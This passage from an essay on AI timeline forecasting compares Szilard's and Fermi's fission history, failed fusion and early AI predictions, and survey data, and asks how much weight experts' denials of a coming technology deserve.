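In a chain reaction, each event sets off at least one more of the same kind. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for London, realised that neutrons might start one. They have no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them as it repels protons. If a nucleus absorbed one neutron and released two, those two could split two more nuclei, which would release four. After 80 doublings there would be more than 10²⁴ neutrons, or about one for every two atoms in a kilogram of uranium. The reaction would produce its own projectiles, so it wouldn't need the energy input that made Cockcroft and Walton's method hopeless.

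In the popular version, Szilard read about Rutherford's speech and had this idea almost at once. An essay about AI in UnHerd puts it "literally the day after" the speech. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, places it in September 1933, at a street crossing near Russell Square.

The scene comes from memories that Szilard recorded decades later. Badash and colleagues accept that the speech bothered him and that the idea came to him on a walk in London, but they don't date the walk. They describe it after a visit to Cambridge, where Szilard proposed a chain reaction that used protons and alpha particles instead of neutrons. Rutherford knew it couldn't work, and Szilard later said he had been "thrown out of Rutherford's office". If the visit came first, Szilard can hardly have thought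 of neutrons on the day after the speech. The earliest firm evidence is a patent application for a neutron chain reaction from spring 1934, so he had the idea within about nine months of the speech, and perhaps much sooner.

He wasn't the only one. In 1934, someone asked the Soviet physicist Lev Landau whether nuclear energy was science fiction. Landau replied that it seemed so with charged particles, but that if anybody found a reaction that neutrons could start and that released more neutrons, "one is all set".

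Neither of them knew of such a reaction. Szilard had hopes for beryllium, which didn't work, and then for indium. He had assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In the last days of 1938 he gave up on indium and wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent. That same month, two chemists in Berlin had found the reaction he needed. He learned of it in January and cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

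Szilard's letter to the Admiralty is better evidence that progress can surprise insiders than the scene at the crossing is. He had been looking for this reaction for almost five years, knew why it would matter, and was ready to move on just as someone else found it.

### Fission and Fermi's 10%

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had fired neutrons at uranium and found barium, an element with a little over half uranium's atomic weight. Lise Meitner, who had worked with them until she fled Germany, and her nephew Otto Frisch concluded that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. They calculated that each split released about 200 MeV. When Frisch told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!"

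To sustain a chain reaction, fission also had to release neutrons, and enough of them had to split further nuclei:

neutrons per fission × share that cause another fission ≥ 1

In March and April 1939, experiments in Paris and New York gave estimates of between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission. The correct figure is about 2.5, so a chain reaction can continue if at least 40% of the neutrons split another nucleus.

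Fermi made his estimate before these measurements. Around 1 February, Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results from Germany, and Fermi, then at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him what he meant. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

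The exchange comes from Szilard's reminiscences, which he dictated about 20 years later. It is plausible, because Fermi's doubts and his "Nuts!" fit what Fermi did at the time, but the exact words and the 10% depend on Szilard's memory alone.

In February 1939, Fermi was giving odds on whether the newly discovered fission reaction could sustain a chain reaction, a few weeks before anyone had measured the number that would decide it. The book's online material gives no date for the conversation. It goes straight from Szilard's walk in 1933 to Fermi's reply, and mentions Germany's "new chancellor", Adolf Hitler, who had been in office for six years by the time Fermi replied. A reader could easily think that Fermi was dismissing chain reactions in general, years before anyone knew about fission.

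He also gave no date. His 10% was the chance that a chain reaction would work at all. It wasn't necessarily a bad estimate, since one in ten of the events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. By March, once there was evidence that fission released neutrons, Szilard and the physicist Edward Teller had persuaded him to reconsider and to delay publishing his results.

Kent's account of such phrases suggests that anyone who heard only "remote possibility" would probably have guessed a probability well below 10%. Rabi asked Fermi for a number and so found out what he meant. Rabi had been one of the scientists who publicly agreed with Rutherford in 1933.

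On 2 December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Fermi's team started, controlled and shut down a chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite. Fermi and his colleagues had already built dozens of experimental piles.

### The two "fifty years"

Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, also used Fermi's doubts in a 2017 essay. He wrote that he believed Fermi had said, about a year after the 10% estimate, that net power from fission was fifty years away if it was possible at all. He admitted that he had not kept the citation. Unlike the 10% estimate, this would be a timeline, and a badly wrong one for the chain reaction itself. But without a source, it is a rumour and can't serve as evidence.

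The same essay says that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. This has a better source, because Wilbur told the story himself in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908. By then he was famous, and was using the remark to explain why he no longer made predictions. A later biography, which Orville authorised, has Wilbur saying that people wouldn't fly for a thousand years.

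Wilbur probably did say something very gloomy in 1901, after a disappointing summer of glider tests, but the different numbers suggest that the "fifty" is unreliable. He may have meant the remark as a forecast, or he may just have been tired and discouraged on the way home. Either way, it shows that someone can feel far from success two years before achieving it.

### How writers on AI use the stories

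In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argues that people can't safely wait for a sign that AGI is near before they start work on making it safe, because no such sign will come. He calls such a sign a fire alarm, because when a fire alarm rings, everyone in the building knows at once that they can leave without looking foolish.

Yudkowsky argues that experts who call a technology distant often mean that they can't see how to build it. This is the case fifty years before the technology arrives, and may still be the case two years before. He also argues that the people furthest ahead determine when a technology arrives, so experts with only average knowledge of the field can miss the signs completely. Experts also judge difficulty by their present tools. Yudkowsky suggests that Rutherford spoke as someone who had to split atoms laboriously, a few at a time, and that AI researchers who struggle with today's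 systems make the same mistake.

Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that AGI is near. He writes that people who said "fifty years" have sometimes been right, and that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. The book's online material is similarly careful. It uses Szilard to show that someone can foresee a drastic change before others do, and Fermi to show that even a great expert's first intuition can be wrong. It also says that some possibilities are too unlikely to deserve attention, even if they could kill us.

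In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell uses the 1933 story to argue that nobody can say when the conceptual breakthroughs he thinks AGI still needs will come. He writes that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours, and concludes that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity. But Szilard had only half a solution, because he lacked a material that would work, and other people took five more years to find one. "Less than 24 hours" describes only how quickly Szilard may have had the idea, and even that is uncertain.

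The essay in UnHerd tells the story from the point of view of an educated reader in the early 1930s. The chemist Frederick Soddy had argued that atomic energy could power cities or destroy them, and Rutherford disagreed. The essay argues that a reader who couldn't judge the physics should have been uncertain, and therefore somewhat afraid. It compares this dispute to the one between Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn that AI could cause human extinction, and Yann LeCun, who has called the idea "preposterously ridiculous".

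This is sensible advice, but the essay goes too far in saying that Soddy was right and Rutherford was wrong, because both were right. Soddy believed that people would one day find a way to release the energy, while Rutherford, in the fuller version of his remark, said that they couldn't do it with the means they had in 1933. As with Kokotajlo and Erdil, much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each man was predicting.

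### What an expert's denial is worth

Listeners can draw three very different conclusions from these stories:

- An expert's denial is weak evidence that a technology is far off.
- A technology can arrive soon after insiders have called it distant or unlikely.
- AGI is near.

The stories of Wright, Szilard and Fermi are enough to establish the second conclusion, which is only that such a thing can happen. The other two conclusions depend on how often experts dismiss a technology, both when it is near and when it isn't.

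Suppose someone gives a technology a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose also that experts deny that a technology is near in 80% of the cases where it arrives within five years, and in 95% of the cases where it doesn't. These numbers are invented, and the first is deliberately unkind to experts. Now imagine 1,000 technologies of this kind:

- 200 arrive within five years, and experts deny 160 of them (80%).
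- 800 don't, and experts deny 760 of them (95%).

Experts have therefore issued 920 denials, and 160 of those technologies arrive within five years anyway:

chance of arrival after a denial = 160 ÷ 920 ≈ 17%

The denial lowers the chance from 20% to 17%. So if experts are this bad at noticing that a technology is near, their denial is very weak evidence, and the first conclusion holds. But the denial still lowers the chance, so experts' mistakes can't make it a reason to expect AGI soon.

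The next table varies how often experts deny technologies that are near. The starting chance stays at 20%, and the denial rate for technologies that aren't near stays at 95%.

| Share of near technologies that experts deny | Chance of arrival after a denial |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 20% |
| 99% | 21% |

A denial raises the chance only in the last row, where experts deny near technologies more often than distant ones. Experts have no obvious reason to do this, and even then the chance rises by only one percentage point.

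Denials by several experts can be stronger evidence than a denial by one. If ten experts with the error rates in the first example independently denied that the technology was near, the chance that it was near would fall from 20% to about 4%. But experts in the same field read the same papers and make the same mistakes. The scientists who backed Rutherford in 1933 all pointed to the same technical limits, so denials from ten of them would have been little more evidence than a denial from one.

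In this example, the absence of a denial is much stronger evidence. Experts fail to deny 40 of the technologies that are near and 40 of those that aren't, so a technology they don't deny has a 50% chance of arriving within five years. This is relevant in 2026 because several of the best-known insiders in AI are announcing that AGI is near. But the 50% depends on experts raising false hopes in only 5% of cases, and researchers have promised human-level AI too early before. If the people who build a technology announce it just as often when it is far off as when it is near, their announcement isn't evidence that it is near.

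This does not make it safe to ignore a technology that experts deny. In the example, the chance is still 17% after the denial, higher than the 10% that Rabi refused to call remote.

### Famous mistakes are a selected sample

People rarely tell stories about experts who correctly said that a technology was far off. Rutherford's speech and Wright's remark are famous because they were soon proved wrong, so a collection of such stories can't show how often experts are wrong. Replacing the invented 80% with a real figure would require a list of technologies that arrived, chosen without regard to what experts had said about them. Replacing the 95% would require a list of technologies that didn't arrive.

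Badash and colleagues come closer to this for atomic energy, because they collect scientists' hopes and doubts from a period of four decades. The table lists some of these statements and roughly how long before the first reactor each was made.

| Scientist | Statement | Years to first reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Soddy, 1903 | The Earth is a store of explosives that may only need a detonator | 39 |
| Rutherford, 1914 | Atomic bombs like those in an H. G. Wells novel don't look promising at present | 29 |
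| Vladimir Vernadsky, 1922 | Atomic energy is inevitable, perhaps soon, perhaps in a century | 20 |
| J. B. S. Haldane, 1924 | It will come, but after travel to the moon | 18 |
| Rutherford, 1933 | "Moonshine" | 9 |
| Albert Einstein, 1934 | Attempts to release the energy are fruitless (a newspaper's wording) | 8 |
| Bohr, 1936 | The more physicists learn, "the remoter this goal seems" | 7 |
| H. C. Dickinson, just before fission | Possible, but not in practice | 4 |
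| Fermi, 1939 | 10% chance of a chain reaction | 4 |

Rutherford, Einstein and Bohr were all right to be sceptical if the question is whether a working reactor was less than five years away. Only Fermi and Dickinson, an official at the US National Bureau of Standards, expressed their doubts within five years of the first reactor. If the event is instead the discovery of fission, Einstein and Bohr spoke within five years of it, but Rutherford spoke five years and three months before it. Rutherford is the best-known example of an expert who was wrong about timing, but he wasn't wrong on the calculation's five-year test whichever event is used.

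The hopeful statements were no better as a guide to timing. A reader of Soddy in 1903 who expected atomic power within ten years would have been wrong, and would have been wrong again in each of the next two decades. Haldane got the order wrong, since the first reactor came 27 years before anyone walked on the moon. Vernadsky's statement has proved the most accurate. He was sure that atomic energy would come but gave a very wide range of dates, much as Ord recommends for AGI.

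Historians also choose memorable statements, and atomic energy is only one technology that did arrive. A fair sample would include energy sources and machines that never worked. With fusion power, for example, people have famously made the opposite mistake of predicting it too early.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that they don't need a fair sample. Yudkowsky is arguing against people who feel safe because prominent researchers see no sign of AGI, and a few cases that surprised the best-informed people are enough to show that this feeling is unreliable. That is a good answer to someone who is certain that AGI is decades away. But it doesn't help decide between a 5% and a 50% chance of AGI within five years, and most of the current disagreement is about such probabilities.

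### Whether anyone had a warning

The possibility of atomic weapons was public six years before Hiroshima. Within weeks of the discovery of fission, newspapers were writing about atomic power and explosions, and a comedian was joking about atom-smashing professors. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that such weapons were conceivable. Yudkowsky writes that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines after Hiroshima, but this is true only of the finished bomb, which the United States built in secret.

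Governments responded quickly as well. On 22 April 1939 a French team published its finding that each fission released 3.5 neutrons. Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. On 26 April a British minister asked colleagues to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could. On 29 April officials and scientists met in Germany and decided to secure the country's uranium stocks.

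The discovery of fission was therefore something like a fire alarm, at least for specialists. It came nearly four years before the first reactor and more than six years before the first atomic bomb, which left time for a good deal of preparation.

But people disagreed about what it meant. Bohr thought in April 1939 that it would take "the entire efforts of a country" to make a bomb. Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, believed that nobody could make one. Fermi spent the summer of 1939 studying cosmic rays. British research was close to ending until the spring of 1940, when Frisch and his colleague Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of one form of uranium, not tons.

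This fits Yudkowsky's essay better, because he expects plenty of signs before AGI and argues only that people will dispute every one of them. The history gives some support to both sides, since the signs of 1939 were disputed and several governments acted on them anyway. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who plans to wait for a warning about AGI, but fear of Nazi Germany did a lot to hurry those governments, and without a war nobody might have acted on a disputed sign.

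Bohr's estimate was also less mistaken than it sounds. The American bomb project cost two billion dollars and required a huge industrial effort, so he was roughly right about what it would take, but he didn't expect a country to do it. AGI forecasts that assume a certain level of spending can go wrong in the same way.

### A mechanism that physicists could test

From early 1939, physicists knew they had to measure how many neutrons each fission of uranium released on average. If the number had been less than one, a chain reaction would have been impossible. Once they knew it was more than two, they could estimate how much uranium a bomb would need, long before anyone had produced that much of the required isotope.

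The quality of the physicists' opinions changed at the same time. When Robert Oppenheimer first heard about fission, he "proved" that it was impossible. A few hours later, he saw the signals on an instrument in the laboratory, and they were clear enough to change his mind. Within minutes he suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power and bombs.

Nobody has found an equivalent number for AGI, and forecasters don't know what value of METR's time horizon would be enough. An AI researcher who feels a breakthrough is close can't point to a measurement that would convince a sceptic as the signals convinced Oppenheimer. So the speed of events after 1938 is a poor guide to how quickly AGI would follow from a promising result.

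The analogy works better for the years before 1938, when physicists had no mechanism either. They knew the nucleus held an enormous amount of energy, much as AI researchers know from the human brain that general intelligence is possible, but they didn't know how to release it. According to Badash and colleagues, all the optimists of the time were counting on making known processes more efficient, and nobody expected a heavy nucleus to break into large pieces.

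Rutherford and the other sceptics were right about the processes they knew but did not foresee one that had yet to be discovered. This supports Russell's view that a breakthrough in AI could come at any time. It gives much less support to forecasters who expect AGI in 2027 or 2028 because of measured trends. Those forecasters mostly assume that existing methods will keep improving until they are good enough, and in nuclear physics the people who relied on that assumption were wrong.

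The two situations also differ in a way that favours the forecasters. Physicists in 1933 were short of break-even by a factor of millions and had no trend to suggest they would close the gap. AI systems already do some of the work in question and have improved quickly for years. That is a reason to take the trends seriously, but it rests on evidence about AI, and the history of atomic energy doesn't strengthen it.

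### Judging the reasons instead of the person

Rutherford's mistake, if he made one, doesn't show that people who doubt early dates for AGI today are equally ignorant. If it did, the same argument would refute everyone who has called something impossible, including the critics who were right that perpetual motion machines can't work. Each denial has to be judged by the reasons for it.

Physicists' reasons varied in quality. Rutherford's case against the accelerator was sound, because he knew how rarely the protons hit their targets and how much energy it took to accelerate them. His argument to Smithells, that a runaway reaction would already have happened on such an old planet, was weak. Frisch reasoned similarly in early 1939, when a colleague suggested a chain reaction to him. He thought that uranium deposits could not still exist if fission released enough neutrons to sustain one.

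*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* says that Fermi's defenders invent this argument for him. It correctly replies that engineers can arrange atoms in ways that nature doesn't. Fermi's team, for example, stacked very pure graphite and uranium in a pattern that no ore deposit has. But Rutherford and Frisch both used the argument, so it wouldn't be surprising if Fermi had thought of it too.

A reader can treat a sceptic's claim about AGI in the same way. Joscha Bach objects that current models need far more text than people do to learn, which is specific enough for others to check whether the gap is shrinking. A researcher who says only that AGI feels very far away might feel the same two years before it arrives, as Wilbur Wright did about flight in 1901.

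Yudkowsky thinks specific objections don't go far enough. He argues that to know AGI is decades away, someone would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and nobody will know that until the work is nearly finished. He is probably right that this rules out confidence in a distant date, but it also rules out confidence in a near one, because someone who doesn't know which pieces are missing can't know that only one or two remain.

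## Fusion power and AI's own failed predictions

Sceptics about early AGI dates tell stories too, about experts who promised technologies that didn't arrive. The best known are about nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter"; fusion power, which people joke is always thirty years away; and the founders of AI research, some of whom expected machines to match people by about 1980. Like the stories about Rutherford and Wright, these are a selection of famous mistakes. For AI, however, researchers have also collected and counted old predictions.

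### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers it was not too much to expect that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to great famines, effortless travel and much longer lives.

Defenders of the nuclear industry have argued that Strauss meant fusion, which he couldn't mention because the US research programme was still secret. In *Too Cheap to Meter*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, finds no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. The speech was about fission, which powers today's reactors. A few days later, reporters on a radio programme asked Strauss about power from "atomic piles", and he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he could discuss fusion, in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

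Strauss told the reporters he was thinking of water, which was then too cheap to be worth metering, so he seems to have meant electricity at a flat rate, not free electricity. His date was vague, since he spoke of his children and grandchildren. But it is fair to call the forecast a failure, because anyone who was a child in 1954 is now over 70 and almost certainly still has an electricity meter.

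Strauss's forecast was badly wrong, but many people in the electricity industry rejected it at the time. The president of an electricity company in Cleveland called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion". Strauss was a well-placed official, but he had told the science writers that a government body shouldn't make predictions and that he was speaking only as a private person.

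### Fusion within two decades

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", as the think tank Gateway House quotes him. Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported this as a forecast that fusion would be producing useful electric power by 1975. Some scientists at the conference thought Bhabha highly optimistic, but he insisted that he was being conservative.

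At a fusion conference in 2008, an official of the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, said Bhabha's prediction had come true "in some sense". Within twenty years of the prediction, physicists had confined very hot gas in a tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic device, and had detected neutrons from fusion. This reading is too generous, because Bhabha meant a practical source of power. His next sentence said the method would solve the world's energy problems forever. As of 2026, no fusion plant supplies electricity to customers.

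Bhabha's predicted date for fusion hardly moved, unlike the receding date in the joke about thirty years. When asked at the next Geneva conference, in 1958, how much longer fusion would take, he answered "Twenty minus two", according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. That moved his date from 1975 to 1976. He was wrong, but he is a poor example of someone who keeps postponing a prediction to avoid being caught out.

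In 1976, the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a different kind of forecast, in which the date for fusion power depended on funding. It set out five schedules, each with its own budget. The planners expected a demonstration power plant by about 1990 with the largest budget, by about 2005 with a moderate one, and never with the smallest. Congress did not sustain the budgets that the faster schedules required, and spending fell in the 1980s.

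The forecast of "fusion by 1990" depended on funding that the planners didn't get, so nobody ever tested it. Anyone who lists it among the failed forecasts leaves out that condition. The forecast could still have been wrong, because the planners had an interest in saying that a bigger budget would bring an earlier reactor and might have said so whether or not it was true.

Strauss and Bhabha can't use the same defence, because they attached no funding condition to their dates. Most AGI forecasters will also find it hard to use. Their forecasts often assume heavy spending, but AI companies have so far raised the money. A deliberate slowdown, however, could leave some of today's forecasts as untested as the 1976 plan.

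### What the founders of AI expected

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this prediction to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources for a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980.

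Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in jobs that machines would do better, as long as the machines are even more useful elsewhere, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. Simon separated what machines would be able to do from which jobs they should do, beginning one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". So his forecast of what machines could do was as sweeping as it sounds, and it was wrong. The context shows only that he didn't expect everyone to be out of work by 1980.

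In a 1957 talk, Simon also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years after the talk.

The most extreme of the famous predictions is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. A colleague who had spent a lot of time with the reporter, Brad Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot the article was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months at a time, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

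Minsky later said that he had agreed with a colleague, John McCarthy, who put the wait at between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser couldn't find Minsky endorsing this before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he had been. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Sceptics would do better to quote this prediction, which was also much too optimistic and which nobody disputes he made.

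The British mathematician I. J. Good gave several dates over eleven years.

| Year | Event | Good's forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ | 13–30 |
| 1962 | Machines that tackle the hardest problems in science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | A machine far better than any person at all intellectual work | More likely than not by 2000 | Up to 35 |
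| 1970 | The same | About 1994, give or take ten years | 14–34 |

Good is close to an example of someone who always thought AI was twenty years away. The middle of his predicted range moved from 1979 to 1994. Suppose his beliefs followed a lopsided curve like the one used earlier, with about a two-thirds probability that AI would arrive in 13 to 30 years. Eleven years without AI would then have moved his median later by less than a year. Unless the rest of the shift is explained by the difference between the events he was predicting, he had changed his mind.

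### How many researchers agreed

Simon, Minsky and Good were prominent but may not have been typical. Muehlhauser found nothing about how soon machines would match people in the great majority of early publications on AI. Researchers with modest expectations may have had less reason to publish them.

Some scientists expressed doubts. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped start the field of AI, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful. Minsky thought an IBM 704, a computer millions of times slower than a modern phone, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Pierce, who told the audience he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would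 have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of AI research in 1965. Researchers at the time mostly ignored or misrepresented him. Muehlhauser had expected the critique to be weak but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) closely examines it as one of five predictions.

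The earliest known survey dates from 1972 and covered 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Of these, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, thought it would take more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. So only about a quarter shared the optimism for which the period is famous.

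Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to between 1956 and 1973, and finds that few experts afterwards discussed the possibility of human-level AI within a few decades. He thinks the AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks such as configuring computer orders. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned their field against overselling. If he is right, the popular story that researchers have promised human-level AI in every decade since the 1950s is false.

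Muehlhauser calls his investigation incomplete and unsystematic. He thinks that if he had studied the arguments for more than 40 hours in the 1960s, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't know this, because he can't read those arguments now without knowing how things turned out.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the most systematic record of old forecasts. Two other researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of them about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong turned each of the 95 into a single year, using the midpoint when someone had given a range.

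Gaps of fifty years between the predictions were common. But 34 of the 95 predicted dates, or 36%, fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This is more than one would expect by chance, since a lopsided curve of the kind used earlier, with a median of 30 years, would put about 18% in that range.

Armstrong and Sotala mention the cynical explanation that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but far enough away that the researcher will have retired before anyone can check the prediction. People also like round numbers. Some of the cluster may also come from converting forecasts to single years. If Armstrong read "within 40 years" as a range rather than a deadline, he could have recorded it as a prediction of 20 years.

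Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. According to AI Impacts, the story is that Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, compared the dates by which people expected to upload their minds to computers with the dates when they would turn seventy. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which analyses an edited version of the collection, found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's ages and how far off they thought AI was, whereas the law implies that older people would expect AI much sooner than younger ones. The data don't support the common jibe that people who predict early dates are just hoping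 not to die.

The paper's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, with 34% of experts and 39% of non-experts predicting AI in 16 to 25 years. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both accept the correction. They had taken a column headed "expert authority" to mean that the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert judgement rather than, say, a model or an argument. Several people, including Good, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

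Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again by what they did.

| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

More than half of the people trying to build AGI expected it in 10 to 25 years, twice the share among other AI researchers. This difference doesn't show which group is more accurate, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it, as with the company founders discussed earlier.

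Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suggested that recent forecasters might be making the same mistakes. But nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction with an earlier date counted as failed, however good or bad its reasoning was. Similarly, every prediction that powered flight would arrive by 1902 had failed, although the Wright brothers flew a year later.

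The collection is also less varied than it seems. AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person, and surveys counted as single predictions. It also added a few missing predictions, which brought the total to 65. Muehlhauser found that 46 of these came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a series of interviews that one blogger conducted in 2011 and 2012. Only three of the 65 were made between 1971 and 1992. People who choose to make public predictions are also unusual, since AI Impacts found that they gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys.

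### Forecasts with recent deadlines

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, counts this as a miss. The number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals still don't have enough.

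These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they don't directly test his forecast, which was about how well AI would perform. AI could read scans better than radiologists and still leave them with plenty of work, because the job includes more than reading scans and because cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more of them. The site graded the forecast by whether AI had displaced radiologists, an outcome Hinton implied but didn't state. Simon's sentence about "any work" is hard to grade for the same reason, as is every AGI forecast that leaves unclear whether it is about a capability or its use.

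In September 2026, five of the eleven forecasts on the site had a final grade. Four were misses: Hinton's, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's about computer code. The one hit was Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Christiano that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in the summer of 2025.

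One correct prediction out of five is weak evidence about AI predictions in general, because the site deliberately picks the "loudest" ones, which are likely to be bolder than average, and five is a tiny sample. Even the correct prediction is hard to interpret because it was a bet, and someone can bet on an event without thinking it likely, as long as they think it likelier than the other person does. Two AI models checked the verdicts, which guards against careless grading but not against badly chosen criteria.

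In March 2025, Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September, and perhaps essentially all of it by about March 2026. Late in 2025, in his Redwood Research post on Anthropic's AGI forecast, Greenblatt judged that the 90% prediction hadn't come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to the company's software. The forecast was too early, but AI had clearly moved in the direction Amodei described.

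Greenblatt also thinks the share of code written by AI is a poor thing to forecast. Anthropic's employees estimated at the time that AI made them only 20–40% faster, although it was writing much of their code. A reader who took "90% of code" to mean that programmers were nearly obsolete would have been misled even if the figure had been right.

Graders of *AI 2027* have checked its individual predictions and also estimated how fast events have moved compared with its story. An early grade put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later one put it at about 75%. On the same scale, Simon's forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years scores 25%, because it took forty. *AI 2027* has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred, but its error is much smaller than those of the 1950s predictions.

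A grade like this covers only the events that should already have happened. The most dramatic events of *AI 2027* come later, when AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates. Two years of fairly accurate forecasts about products and test scores are only weak evidence about whether this will happen.

Other forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that most experts were surprised by how quickly language models improved in 2022 and 2023. Todd's scores for superforecasters and AI experts, described earlier, also suggest underestimation, as does METR's November report, which surprised even the AI Futures Project.

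The same group of forecasters can underestimate AI progress on some tasks and overestimate it on others. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares what AI researchers predicted in 2016 with what happened. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python and give good answers to open-ended factual questions by 2026. It did the first in 2021 and the second in 2022. They also expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, but neither had happened when the essay appeared.

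*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an earlier study of 64 AI questions settled by 2021, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus users had expected faster progress than occurred. A sceptic writing in 2021 could have cited this as a reason to move every AI forecast later, but over the next two years progress was faster than most experts had predicted.

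### Whether AGI is always twenty years away

The saying is a fair description of Good and of about a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined, but not of the rest or of the computer scientists of 1972. For most of the 1970s and 1980s, there are hardly any published predictions with dates to check it against.

The claim that AGI is always twenty years away fits the surveys of the past decade even less well. If it were true, the wait that researchers expect would stay the same from one survey to the next, but in the AI Impacts surveys it has shrunk by more than half.

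| Year of survey | Median date for HLMI | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
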